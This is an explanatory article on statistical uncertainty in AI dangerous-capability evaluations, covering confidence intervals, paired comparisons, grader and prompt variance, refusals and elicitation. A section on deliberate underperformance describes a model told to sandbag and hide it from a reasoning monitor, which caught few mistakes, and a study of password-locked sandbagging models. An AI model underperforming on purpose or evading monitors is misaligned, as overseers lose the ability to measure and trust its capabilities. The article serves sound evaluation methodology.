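The sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks i and j in the same group, so each pair counts twice. Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on the two tasks, and s̄ is the average score on the whole test. If the model tends to pass or fail related tasks together, the products in the sum are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

If the 100 invented tasks had come in 20 groups of five, and the model had always passed or failed a whole group together, the developer would have had only 20 independent results. Its standard uncertainty would have been about 0.11 instead of 0.049. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the unclustered 0.44. On another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by only about 10%, so evaluators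 have to calculate it for each test. Miller suggests reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions, which would let readers see that 100 tasks on five networks are weaker evidence than 100 tasks on 50.

Later researchers have mostly moved towards hierarchical models, which directly represent attempts within tasks and tasks within groups. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) published a framework of this kind for AISI in *HiBayES*, and NIST's mixed models are of the same type. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and reports that those ignoring the grouping gave biased estimates, which could lead evaluators to see differences between models that did not exist.

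### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Reports often compare a new model with an older one, as SecureBio did. If the two models attempted different tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √( SE_A² + SE_B² ), where A and B are the models. If they attempted the same tasks, this formula doesn't account for the uncertainty their scores share, which comes from having drawn an easy or hard set of tasks.

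Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison. The evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each task, then calculates the standard error of those differences:

SE(paired) = √( Var(d) / n )

Here d is the difference between the models' scores on a task, and Var(d) is its variance across the n tasks. The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the models' scores correlate across tasks. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores on popular tests.

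Suppose the invented developer's previous model had solved 50 of the same 100 tasks. Both models solved 45, the new one alone solved 17, and the old one alone solved 5. The new model's score is 0.12 higher. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a 95% interval for the difference of −0.02 to 0.26, so the developer could not be sure there was any improvement. The paired interval is 0.03 to 0.21, which excludes zero. A developer that wants to report "no significant increase in capability" could therefore do so by choosing the weaker, unpaired method.

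Repeated attempts also help more in a paired comparison. Pairing largely cancels out differences in task difficulty, so much of the remaining variation comes from the models' inconsistency, which averaging over attempts can reduce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures the benefit on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models scoring around 50%, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect is about 11 percentage points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

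Evaluators can calculate how many questions a test needs before they build it. In Miller's example, a test needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 percentage points. Few tests of dangerous capabilities are near that size, so a report that finds "no difference" should state the smallest difference the test could reliably have detected.

### Why small tests need another kind of interval

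Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an accurate 95% confidence interval if the score would follow a bell curve over many repetitions. By the central limit theorem (CLT), it nearly does when a test has thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this is a bad assumption for the small, specialized tests that evaluators increasingly use.

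One study used simulation to check how often different types of confidence interval contain the true success rate, because nobody knows that rate for real models. It drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, it generated 200 simulated sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 sets in all. The usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time on tests with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests.

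The usual formula for the standard error fails most seriously when the observed success rate, p, is near 0 or 1, where dangerous-capability results often fall. If a model fails every task, p and the standard error are both 0, and the confidence interval shrinks to a single point. A model with a true success rate of 5% will fail all 20 tasks in a test about 36% of the time, and the interval will then contain only zero.

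Bootstrap intervals, which Anthropic used for its virology test, don't solve this. If every result is a failure, every resample contains only failures, and the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals also had poor coverage in small tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reached the same conclusion from separate simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reached it too, and added that the two worst methods are the most common in practice.

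Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval goes through the possible true rates and keeps those that could plausibly have produced the observed score, using the standard error that each candidate rate would imply. Its limits are:

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The z² terms move the interval's centre towards one half and keep its width above zero when p is 0 or 1.

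The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each true rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every rate as equally plausible, then after S successes in n tasks the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S. The evaluator reports the range that holds the middle 95% of this distribution. Given the prior, readers can interpret this range, unlike a confidence interval, as having a 95% probability of containing the true rate. The distribution also gives the probability that the true rate exceeds a given threshold.

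For the invented test, both methods give 0.52 to 0.71, while the usual formula gives 0.52 to 0.72. The choice hardly matters for a score near the middle with 100 tasks. But the better methods take one line of code, so there is little reason to keep a formula that becomes unreliable as the score approaches 0.

Bowyer and colleagues answer the usual complaint about Bayesian intervals, that the prior is a matter of opinion, by saying that a flat prior lets the results determine the interval. Even when they made the flat prior wrong by simulating models that were mostly strong or mostly weak, coverage was generally at least as good as with the usual formula. In small tests with grouped or paired data, a Bayesian model that included the structure had the best coverage, and Miller's clustered standard errors had worse coverage, so a developer with 20 groups of tasks should be wary of a clustered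 interval. No method makes a tiny sample informative, though, and Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### What zero successes can rule out

A model's failure on every attempt is among the most reassuring results a report can contain, but the strength of that evidence depends almost entirely on the number of attempts.

If the true success rate is r and the attempts are independent, the chance of failing all n of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For 20 attempts it is about 14%, as in the GPT-6 Astra example, because a model that succeeds 14% of the time would fail all 20 about 5% of the time. This is a one-sided 95% bound, since the evaluator wants only an upper limit. A two-sided interval calculated the same way would reach 17%, so evaluators should state in the report which kind they used.

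| Attempts, all failures | Highest true rate still allowed (one-sided 95%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If no attempts succeed, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, as long as there are at least about 20 attempts. A developer that considers a 1% success rate dangerous therefore needs about 300 attempts without a success to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

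The evaluator's choice of attempts determines which success rate the bound applies to. Twenty attempts at one task give a bound on the success rate for that task, while one attempt at each of 20 tasks gives a bound on the average success rate across tasks of that kind, if the 20 tasks resemble a random sample.

The same calculation gives a lower bound when a model always succeeds. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that both models compromised in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The one-sided bound puts its true success rate on Zero Energy at 78% or more, but doesn't extend to other networks.

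### Average success and at least one success

A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts has an estimated success rate of 5%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 1% to 24%. The one success also shows that the model can do the task. A report should include both findings and distinguish how often the model succeeds from whether it can succeed at all.

If a model's true success rate is 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 64% in 20 attempts and over 99% in 100. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) gives the general formulas. If θ is the model's chance of solving a task on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ. The chance that all k attempts succeed, known as pass^k, is θᵏ. The evaluator averages either quantity over the tasks.

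These other figures can't be calculated from a single average. If the invented model can solve 62 of its tasks every time and the rest never, it will still solve 62 when given ten attempts per task. If it has a 62% chance on every task, it will solve practically all of them in ten attempts. The developer ran each task once, so its data fit both possibilities. Its threshold of 0.70 is also unclear until the policy states how many attempts the model gets.

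Someone looking for a software vulnerability can often quickly check whether an attack works and try again if it doesn't, so the chance of at least one success in several attempts is the more useful measure. The average success rate matters more for someone following a laboratory protocol, who might spend weeks finding out that the model's advice was wrong.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on one set of cyber tests and solved 20 of 22 challenges (91%) "at least once" on another. Part of the gap may come from counting a challenge as solved after a single success, so the two percentages don't show that the model was much better at the 22 challenges.

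Evaluators can't estimate a model's chance of solving a task at least once in k attempts by plugging in its success rate from a few attempts. If the model fails all five attempts at a task, its estimated success rate is zero, which implies it would fail even with 1,000 attempts and understates its capability. Tironi and colleagues recommend making at least k attempts per task where possible. Otherwise, they estimate how success rates are distributed across tasks and extrapolate from that distribution. Using this method to predict performance over 60 attempts from five attempts per task cut the average error by a factor of between 2 and 10, depending on the dataset. With only 30 tasks, the intervals were still 25 to 30 percentage points wide.

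### Tasks that nobody drew at random

An obvious objection to applying all this to dangerous capabilities is that specialists pick the tasks by hand, perhaps because they matter for a particular threat or are safe to grade. Nobody draws the tasks from a population, and it isn't clear that one exists. The figure of 0.049 would then describe random sampling that didn't take place.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the most recent programming problems, not a random sample, and they call the wider population an idealization. One response is to stop estimating generalized accuracy and report an interval only for the tasks in the test. Wang thinks this is right when the goal is to answer those particular questions, as in a driving test with published questions or an attempt to solve a famous open problem. The ten pathogens in Anthropic's DNA test may be another case.

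For most safety verdicts, this response makes matters worse. The developer still wants to conclude something about what the model could do outside the test, and that conclusion still depends on the choice of tasks, but the interval no longer includes the uncertainty from that choice. In the invented example, this would cut the standard uncertainty from 0.049 to perhaps 0.024, so the report would look more precise because the developer was less sure what its tasks represented.

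It seems better to keep the wider interval and treat it as roughly the minimum uncertainty for a test of this size. Even a random draw of 100 tasks would have given a standard uncertainty of about 0.049, and hand-picking tasks can add a bias that no sampling formula can measure. Expert judgments of difficulty offer little protection against this bias. NIST found only a weak relationship between how hard question writers thought their GPQA-Diamond questions were and how hard they were for the models.

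"Roughly" is needed because careful selection can also make a test more representative than a random draw would. If the specialists covered every important type of task in the right proportions, 0.049 may be slightly too large. Outsiders can't judge this unless the developer explains how it chose the tasks.

Zhou and colleagues report both intervals, which requires no extra runs if the evaluator has already run each task more than once. A developer can also make the population of tasks less hypothetical by writing down the rules for creating tasks, having specialists produce more than the test needs, and drawing the test from that pool at random. The developer in the example could then describe its result as "0.62, with a standard uncertainty of 0.049 from sampling, for single attempts at tasks written to these rules".

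## Variation from prompts, graders and test settings

The standard uncertainty of 0.049 in the invented test covers the choice of tasks and the randomness of single attempts. It leaves out variation from the developer's choice of prompt, grader and software. Another competent evaluator could have chosen differently and got a different score from the same model on the same tasks.

Suppose the developer finds that the score has a standard deviation of 0.04 across several equally sensible prompts and 0.03 across equally sensible graders. If the two sources of variation are unrelated, the developer can combine them by squaring the standard deviations, adding the squares and taking the square root, which gives 0.05. The choice of prompt and grader then adds about as much uncertainty as the choice of tasks.

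### Why more tasks don't remove it

A grader that is stricter than most will usually be strict on the four-hundredth task as well as the first, so averaging over more tasks doesn't cancel its strictness. The same goes for a prompt that leaves the model unsure what form its answer should take. Writing 300 more tasks would halve the invented developer's sampling error and leave the rest where it was:

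| Tasks | Sampling | Prompt and grader | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.070 |
| 400 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

A bigger test can make a report more misleading. If the score stayed at 0.62 with 400 tasks, a 95% interval based on sampling alone would run from 0.57 to 0.67, which excludes the threshold of 0.70. Including variation from the prompt and grader would widen the interval to 0.51–0.73, which contains the threshold.

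*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) demonstrated the problem with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Messing had three AI graders score 4,676 of these comparisons with five versions of the grading prompt, and treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. Ordinary 95% intervals from a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, coverage fell to 78% because the intervals had narrowed around the result of one grader and one prompt. Coverage stayed at 95% or more for intervals that accounted for the choice of grader and prompt.

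Some of the variation averages out. Two graders may be equally strict overall but disagree about particular answers, which statisticians call an interaction between task and grader. These disagreements largely cancel over many tasks. However, adding tasks does not remove a shift that affects all of them together.

### Total Evaluation Error

Messing's method for measuring these sources, Total Evaluation Error, adapts generalizability theory. Specialists in educational and psychological testing developed that theory to work out how much a score depends on the examiner, the occasion and the choice of questions.

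The evaluator starts with a small pilot that crosses the factors, so that every task meets every prompt and every grader, with several repeats of each combination. The evaluator then fits a mixed model, as NIST did, to estimate one variance for each factor and one for each interaction between two factors. For n tasks, v versions of the prompt, g graders and r repeats at a fixed temperature, the variance of the average score is:

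V(task)/n + V(prompt)/v + V(grader)/g + V(task × prompt)/(nv) + V(task × grader)/(ng) + V(prompt × grader)/(vg) + V(rest)/(nvgr)

The combined standard uncertainty is the square root of this sum. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by n, so the evaluator needs more prompts or graders to shrink the other three. The evaluator can project the error of other designs before running them by putting different values of n, v, g and r into the formula, then use the same formula to calculate the interval for the full test. Messing used such projections to decide how to spend a fixed budget on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and roughly halved the estimation error.

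Messing applied the method to safety classification, in which AI graders decide whether content is safe. The design had 141 items in 12 hazard categories, five prompts, three temperatures, three graders and eight repeats, which comes to 50,760 gradings in a full crossing. (Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is.)

In an earlier version of the analysis, disagreement between graders about particular items accounted for 44% of the variance in individual gradings, the largest share, and differences between items accounted for another 18%. The estimated share of safe content was 94.2%, plus or minus 2.8 percentage points. Doubling the number of items would have reduced the variance of that estimate by 39%, while adding five more repeats would have reduced it by less than 0.1%. Using a single grader would have more than doubled the variance.

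Messing's November 2026 revision gives a different breakdown because it treats the three graders as a sample of those an evaluator might have used. The earlier formula treated them as the only graders of interest, so differences in their overall strictness didn't count as error. In the revision, the choice of grader accounts for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and item-by-grader disagreement accounts for 16.7%. In this study and another on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

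Prompt wording alone accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in the revised safety analysis, but interactions between prompt and grader account for 12.4%. These interactions arise when a wording makes one grader stricter and another more lenient. A wording can therefore have almost no effect on the average across graders but still change the scores from the one grader a developer uses.

### Where prompt wording matters more

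In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) found much larger effects from wording. Zhang collected six models' responses to 400 requests from HarmBench, a set of mostly harmful requests, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them using 12 versions of the grading prompt, all with the same definition of harm. The grader marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful, depending on the prompt. The standard deviation across the 12 prompts is about 9 percentage points, four times the sampling error of a score like this on 400 requests. For GPT-4.1, the range was only 2.1 points.

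Zhang's main experiment used only one grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it couldn't separate the general effect of a wording from its effect on that model. This may explain part of the contrast with Messing's result. The effect also varied by subject. Across all six models, the harmful share moved by up to 39.6 points for requests involving copyright but by only 4.3 for chemical and biological ones. The 4.3-point change is still proportionally large, because the average harmful share for those requests was just 5.5%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports that AI graders are better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

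Zhang didn't compare the grades with human grades, so the experiment doesn't show which wording was most accurate. Averaging over all 12 wordings would give a more stable figure, but it could still be wrong if the grader tends to be too lenient under every wording.

AI graders can also give different answers to exactly the same prompt. To account for this, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 AI graders two wordings of each request, repeated both, and compared agreement across wordings with agreement across identical repeats. Rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, and by far the most on ratings from 1 to 5. Evaluation reports use similar scales, such as the 1-to-10 scale for test awareness in Anthropic's work on Mythos 5.2, so a cut-off like "6 or more" is worth checking with several wordings. Equivalent prompts are hard to write, though. Bellibatlu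 and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark, partly because one prompt had accidentally reversed the meaning of the answers and inflated the disagreement.

The wording of a question can also affect whether the tested model answers it correctly. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed test questions without changing their meaning, for instance by adding typos, spaces or quotation marks. These changes accounted for about half the variance in whether answers were correct for most of the freely downloadable models, and over a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of this variance arises because models can answer the same question differently each time.

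Those shares describe individual answers, so they aren't directly comparable with Messing's shares for an average score. A typo that makes some answers wrong and others right may barely change the average, although the average did usually fall. Under the most damaging change in each of four groups, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.6 percentage points and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.1. A single change altered the ranking of six downloadable models in 63% of cases.

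The largest effects come from prompts that don't fit the scoring method. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small models to reason before answering multiple-choice science questions, but scored the responses with a program that read only the first character. A response that began "Let me think" counted as wrong whatever its final answer. Apparent accuracy fell by 72% to 88%, and four of the five models scored worse than random guessing. Rescoring the same responses with a different program raised average accuracy by 61 to 67 percentage points.

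The size of "prompt variation" depends on which prompts an evaluator includes in the comparison. In Messing's MMLU study, prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. That figure excludes a prompt that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many responses to be cut off before the answer. Including it would have raised the prompt share to 70%. It seems right to exclude a broken prompt, since no competent evaluator would keep using it, but the report should state the reason. Otherwise a developer could exclude any prompt that gave an unwelcome score by calling it broken.

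### Software and computing resources

AI agents rely on software, called a scaffold or harness, that gives them tools, keeps track of what has happened and turns their output into actions. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standardized scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold setting on a customer-service test lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.667 to 0.400. The difference was four tasks out of 15, each attempted once, so chance may have contributed.

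Computing resources can also affect scores. In Anthropic's internal experiments, described in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Infrastructure problems can also prevent some tasks from running. Epoch AI notes that, because of such problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. Counting the missing 23 as failures instead of leaving them out could lower a score by up to 4.6 percentage points.

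Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured the reliability of rankings on 22 agent benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that other tasks and scaffolds would give the same ranking. Rankings of complete systems (a model with a particular scaffold) scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the models themselves scored 0.15 to 0.84. Many of the benchmarks had data from only two or three scaffolds. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1.

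The choice of scaffold doesn't usually outweigh a large difference between models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, across many benchmarks, the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects. A reader can therefore trust a large gap between two models more than a small one. A score close to a threshold is harder to interpret, because a different scaffold may shift it by the few points needed to cross.

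The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0 cover only variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models in the ranking. In a reanalysis, Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and for models doing better with some scaffolds than others, and the intervals then overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### Two versions of one virology test

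The September system card from Anthropic includes a case where a new implementation reversed the order of two models. Anthropic had updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to support the thinking and effort settings of newer models. It published these scores:

| Model | Legacy version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
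| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 0.58 |

Opus 5 leads Mythos 5 by 0.03 on the legacy version and trails it by 0.04 on the updated one. Anthropic doesn't think these gaps reflect meaningful differences in the models' ability to help with known weapons. That view is convincing for the comparison with human experts, who averaged 0.221, because every model scored more than twice that on either version.

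It's a less convincing basis for ranking the models. Someone who compared the 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 with the legacy score for Opus 5 would conclude the new model was slightly weaker, but the updated scores suggest it is slightly stronger.

Testing two models with the same prompt and grader removes any shift that affects both equally, which is one advantage of the paired comparisons that Miller recommends, but it can't remove a shift that helps one model and hurts the other. Anthropic also couldn't convert old scores to the new version by adding a constant, since one score rose and the other fell. The cause may be the settings or just inconsistency between attempts, and the averages alone aren't enough to tell which. Readers know about the problem only because Anthropic ran both older models on the updated version and published the results.

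### Reporting the best of several setups

A developer that tries several prompts and graders also has several scores to choose from. If the setups are equally good and their scores follow a bell curve, choosing the highest of K scores inflates the result, on average, by:

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation between setups, and the first part is the expected highest value among K random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. In the invented test, σ for the prompt and grader together is 0.05. If the average over all sensible setups is 0.62, the developer can expect these results:

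| Setups tried | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Companies competing on a leaderboard want the highest score, but a developer that wants to avoid stronger safeguards has an incentive to report a low one. By choosing among ten setups, it could report 0.54 for a model that another developer might report at the threshold.

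Messing calculated the effect for Chatbot Arena, where 27 private variants of Llama 4 competed before its launch and only the best result became public. Choosing the best of 27 would add about 45 rating points under human voting, 56 with a single AI grader and prompt, and 32 with an average over three graders and five prompts. Messing projects that with the larger number of votes typical at launch, the inflation would fall to 10 points under human voting and 7 with the average, but only to 41 with a single grader and prompt.

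In a safety test, searching for the setup that gives the highest score can be a legitimate part of elicitation, because someone misusing the model would also keep the best prompt. The report should then call the result a maximum and state how many setups the developer tried and the average score across them.

The developer should maximize the score only over things that an attacker could also choose, such as prompts and tools. A lenient grader raises the score without making the model more useful to the attacker. In the invented test, the standard deviation between prompts is 0.04, so choosing the best of ten prompts with the grader held fixed would give a score of about 0.68. In a real test, some of the winning prompt's advantage could be luck on those particular tasks and attempts, and running that prompt again on fresh tasks would show how much remains.

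### What to average, what to fix and what a pilot costs

Averaging makes sense when an evaluator has no good reason to prefer one option over another, as with two clear wordings of the same question. Other settings are deliberate choices. Messing puts temperature in this group because low and high temperatures can produce different kinds of behavior, so an average over them may not describe any setting that people use. In the ideology study, temperature accounted for less than 0.01% of the variance, but that may not hold for other tests.

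| Factor | Treatment | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Average over several sound versions, or search for the strongest | Number of versions and the range of scores |
| AI grader | Average over several models and check a sample against people | Graders, their instructions and how often they disagreed |
| Temperature | Fix | The value |
| Scaffold, tools and computing resources | Fix at a level that real users could reach; add a second scaffold if the claim is about the model itself | Software version, limits and failed runs |
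| Test implementation and scoring rule | Fix; rerun older models after a change | Version and scores before and after |

For the invented developer, averaging over four prompts and three graders would reduce the prompt part of the uncertainty from 0.04 to 0.02 and the grader part from 0.03 to about 0.017. With the original 100 tasks, the combined standard uncertainty would be 0.055, almost the same as for 400 tasks with one prompt and one grader. Both designs need 400 model runs, but the first requires 300 fewer tasks and three gradings of each answer.

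Messing suggests a pilot with at least 30 items, three prompts and five repeats, or about 450 model calls, which costs little for short questions. Using three graders would take 1,350 gradings, but the developer can store the tested model's answers and regrade them without rerunning the model. For long agent tasks, a pilot that varies the prompts could cost more than the main test, in which the hypothetical developer ran its model only 100 times. The developer might have to use fewer repeats or vary the prompts on only some tasks.

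A pilot with three prompts gives only a rough estimate of how much results vary between prompts, because it provides only three averages. If their standard deviation was 0.04, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 0.02 to 0.25, even if the developer had measured each average perfectly. With five prompts, it would run from about 0.02 to 0.11. The developer can use estimates from similar tests to narrow the interval, but it should say where they came from.

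## Errors that make a model look less or more capable than it is

Averaging over prompts and graders helps when some give scores that are too high and others give scores that are too low, but it doesn't reduce an error that every setup shares. If the invented model refused the same ten tasks whatever the prompt, its score would be too low every time, and the close agreement between prompts would make the result look more reliable than it was.

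When a developer wants to report that a model is below a threshold, errors that lower the score are the dangerous ones. Errors that raise the score can lead to unnecessary safeguards, or hide errors that lower it by cancelling them out.

| Source of error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Weak prompts or tools, or a small computing budget | Score too low |
| Refusals scored as failures | Score too low |
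| Deliberate underperformance | Score too low |
| A tested version weaker than the one people will use | Score too low |
| Test questions or answers in the training data | Score too high |
| Cheating on the test | Score too high |
| A lenient grader | Score too high |
| Recognition of the test | Behavior looks safer; the effect on capability scores varies |
| Differences between the test and real use | Either direction |

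### Refusals

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many dangerous-capability tests consist of such requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two scores for each of four biology tests, with thresholds based on how well experts did:

| Test | Threshold | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
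| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

How refusals are scored changes the result only for the 60-question tacit knowledge test, where the two scores differ by the equivalent of 16 questions. SecureBio, which also tested the model, leaves out refused questions. Doing that here would give about 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%, with a 95% interval from 73% to 94%, so it would be unclear whether the model scores above the threshold. Leaving out refused questions would also mean assuming that the model would do equally well on them, though they may be unusually hard or easy.

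Counting refusals as successes is cautious, but it makes models hard to compare. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the largest jumps in its reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

Outside evaluators often have to test the public version of a model with its safeguards on. Claude Fable 5 either refused flagged questions or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The first figure partly measures Opus 4.8, and the second partly measures the safeguards. The same test could also give a different score after a safeguard update. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology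 safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%.

### Testing a version without safeguards

Developers call a model version trained without safeguards "helpful-only". Testing this version avoids most refusals, but it may be worse in other ways. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generally red-teamed an earlier helpful-only version and took several scores on known biological weapons from it, but ran the automated tests for novel weapons on the final model.

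This version still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspects that some of the model's scientific weaknesses were also more pronounced in it than in the final version. Red teamers had reported scaling errors, guessed figures and plans that stayed too optimistic until challenged. Such weaknesses are among Anthropic's reasons for concluding that the model falls short of its higher biological threshold, so testing a weaker version biased the evidence towards that conclusion.

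Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its conclusion, but wrote that the concerns "modestly reduce our level of confidence". This is useful because it connects a known error to the strength of the conclusion. An estimate of the error's size would make it more useful. Anthropic could get one by having experts blindly rate both versions on tasks that neither refuses. The card is also inconsistent about which version Anthropic tested. Its summary of findings states that all the evaluations used the final version, but the biology section describes using the earlier one.

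OpenAI ran both versions on three new biology tests. The helpful-only version did worse at predicting protein function (0.35 against 0.40) and slightly better on the other two tests. Neither version was consistently stronger, so it makes sense to run both and report the higher score, as OpenAI did for the protein test.

Evaluators can also test a weaker version of a model by accident. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in its *Best Practice* guide that a provider may serve a compressed or misconfigured copy of the model. It recommends running a few questions first and investigating any large difference from published scores.

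### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also instructed it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance by the model.

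The experiment shows what the model can do when told to, but not that it underperforms without being told to. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, which is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring would have detected it.

Researchers can measure how much a check misses by testing it on models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform unless a condition was met, such as a password in the prompt, and another team tried to identify those models. Meeting the condition had to raise each model's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task. The first team also built harmless models designed to trigger false alarms. A developer could use the same method to find the smallest underperformance that its own checks reliably catch, then report that figure next to "we found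 no sandbagging."

### How much more effort raises scores

The best recent measurements of the elicitation gap concern computing budgets, which evaluators usually count in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. The models had large budgets, could summarize earlier work when they ran short of space, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model made ten attempts at each task, and in five of them it learned whether each answer was right.

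The table shows the average gain on each benchmark from raising the budget from its usual level to the largest tested. The last column divides this gain by the logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets, because that ratio differs so much between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
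| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on Terminal-Bench is misleading because its usual budget was already close to the larger one. Scores there were rising almost as steeply as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, over 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference, so a developer can't apply the gap from one kind of test to another. The FrontierMath figure is also rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

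Allowing repeated submissions raised scores on every benchmark, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam compared with the first submission. On the latter, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it wasn't. Such feedback is more common in cyberattacks than in laboratory work. Some of the gain without feedback is also hard to use in practice, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, and a user might not know which one to choose.

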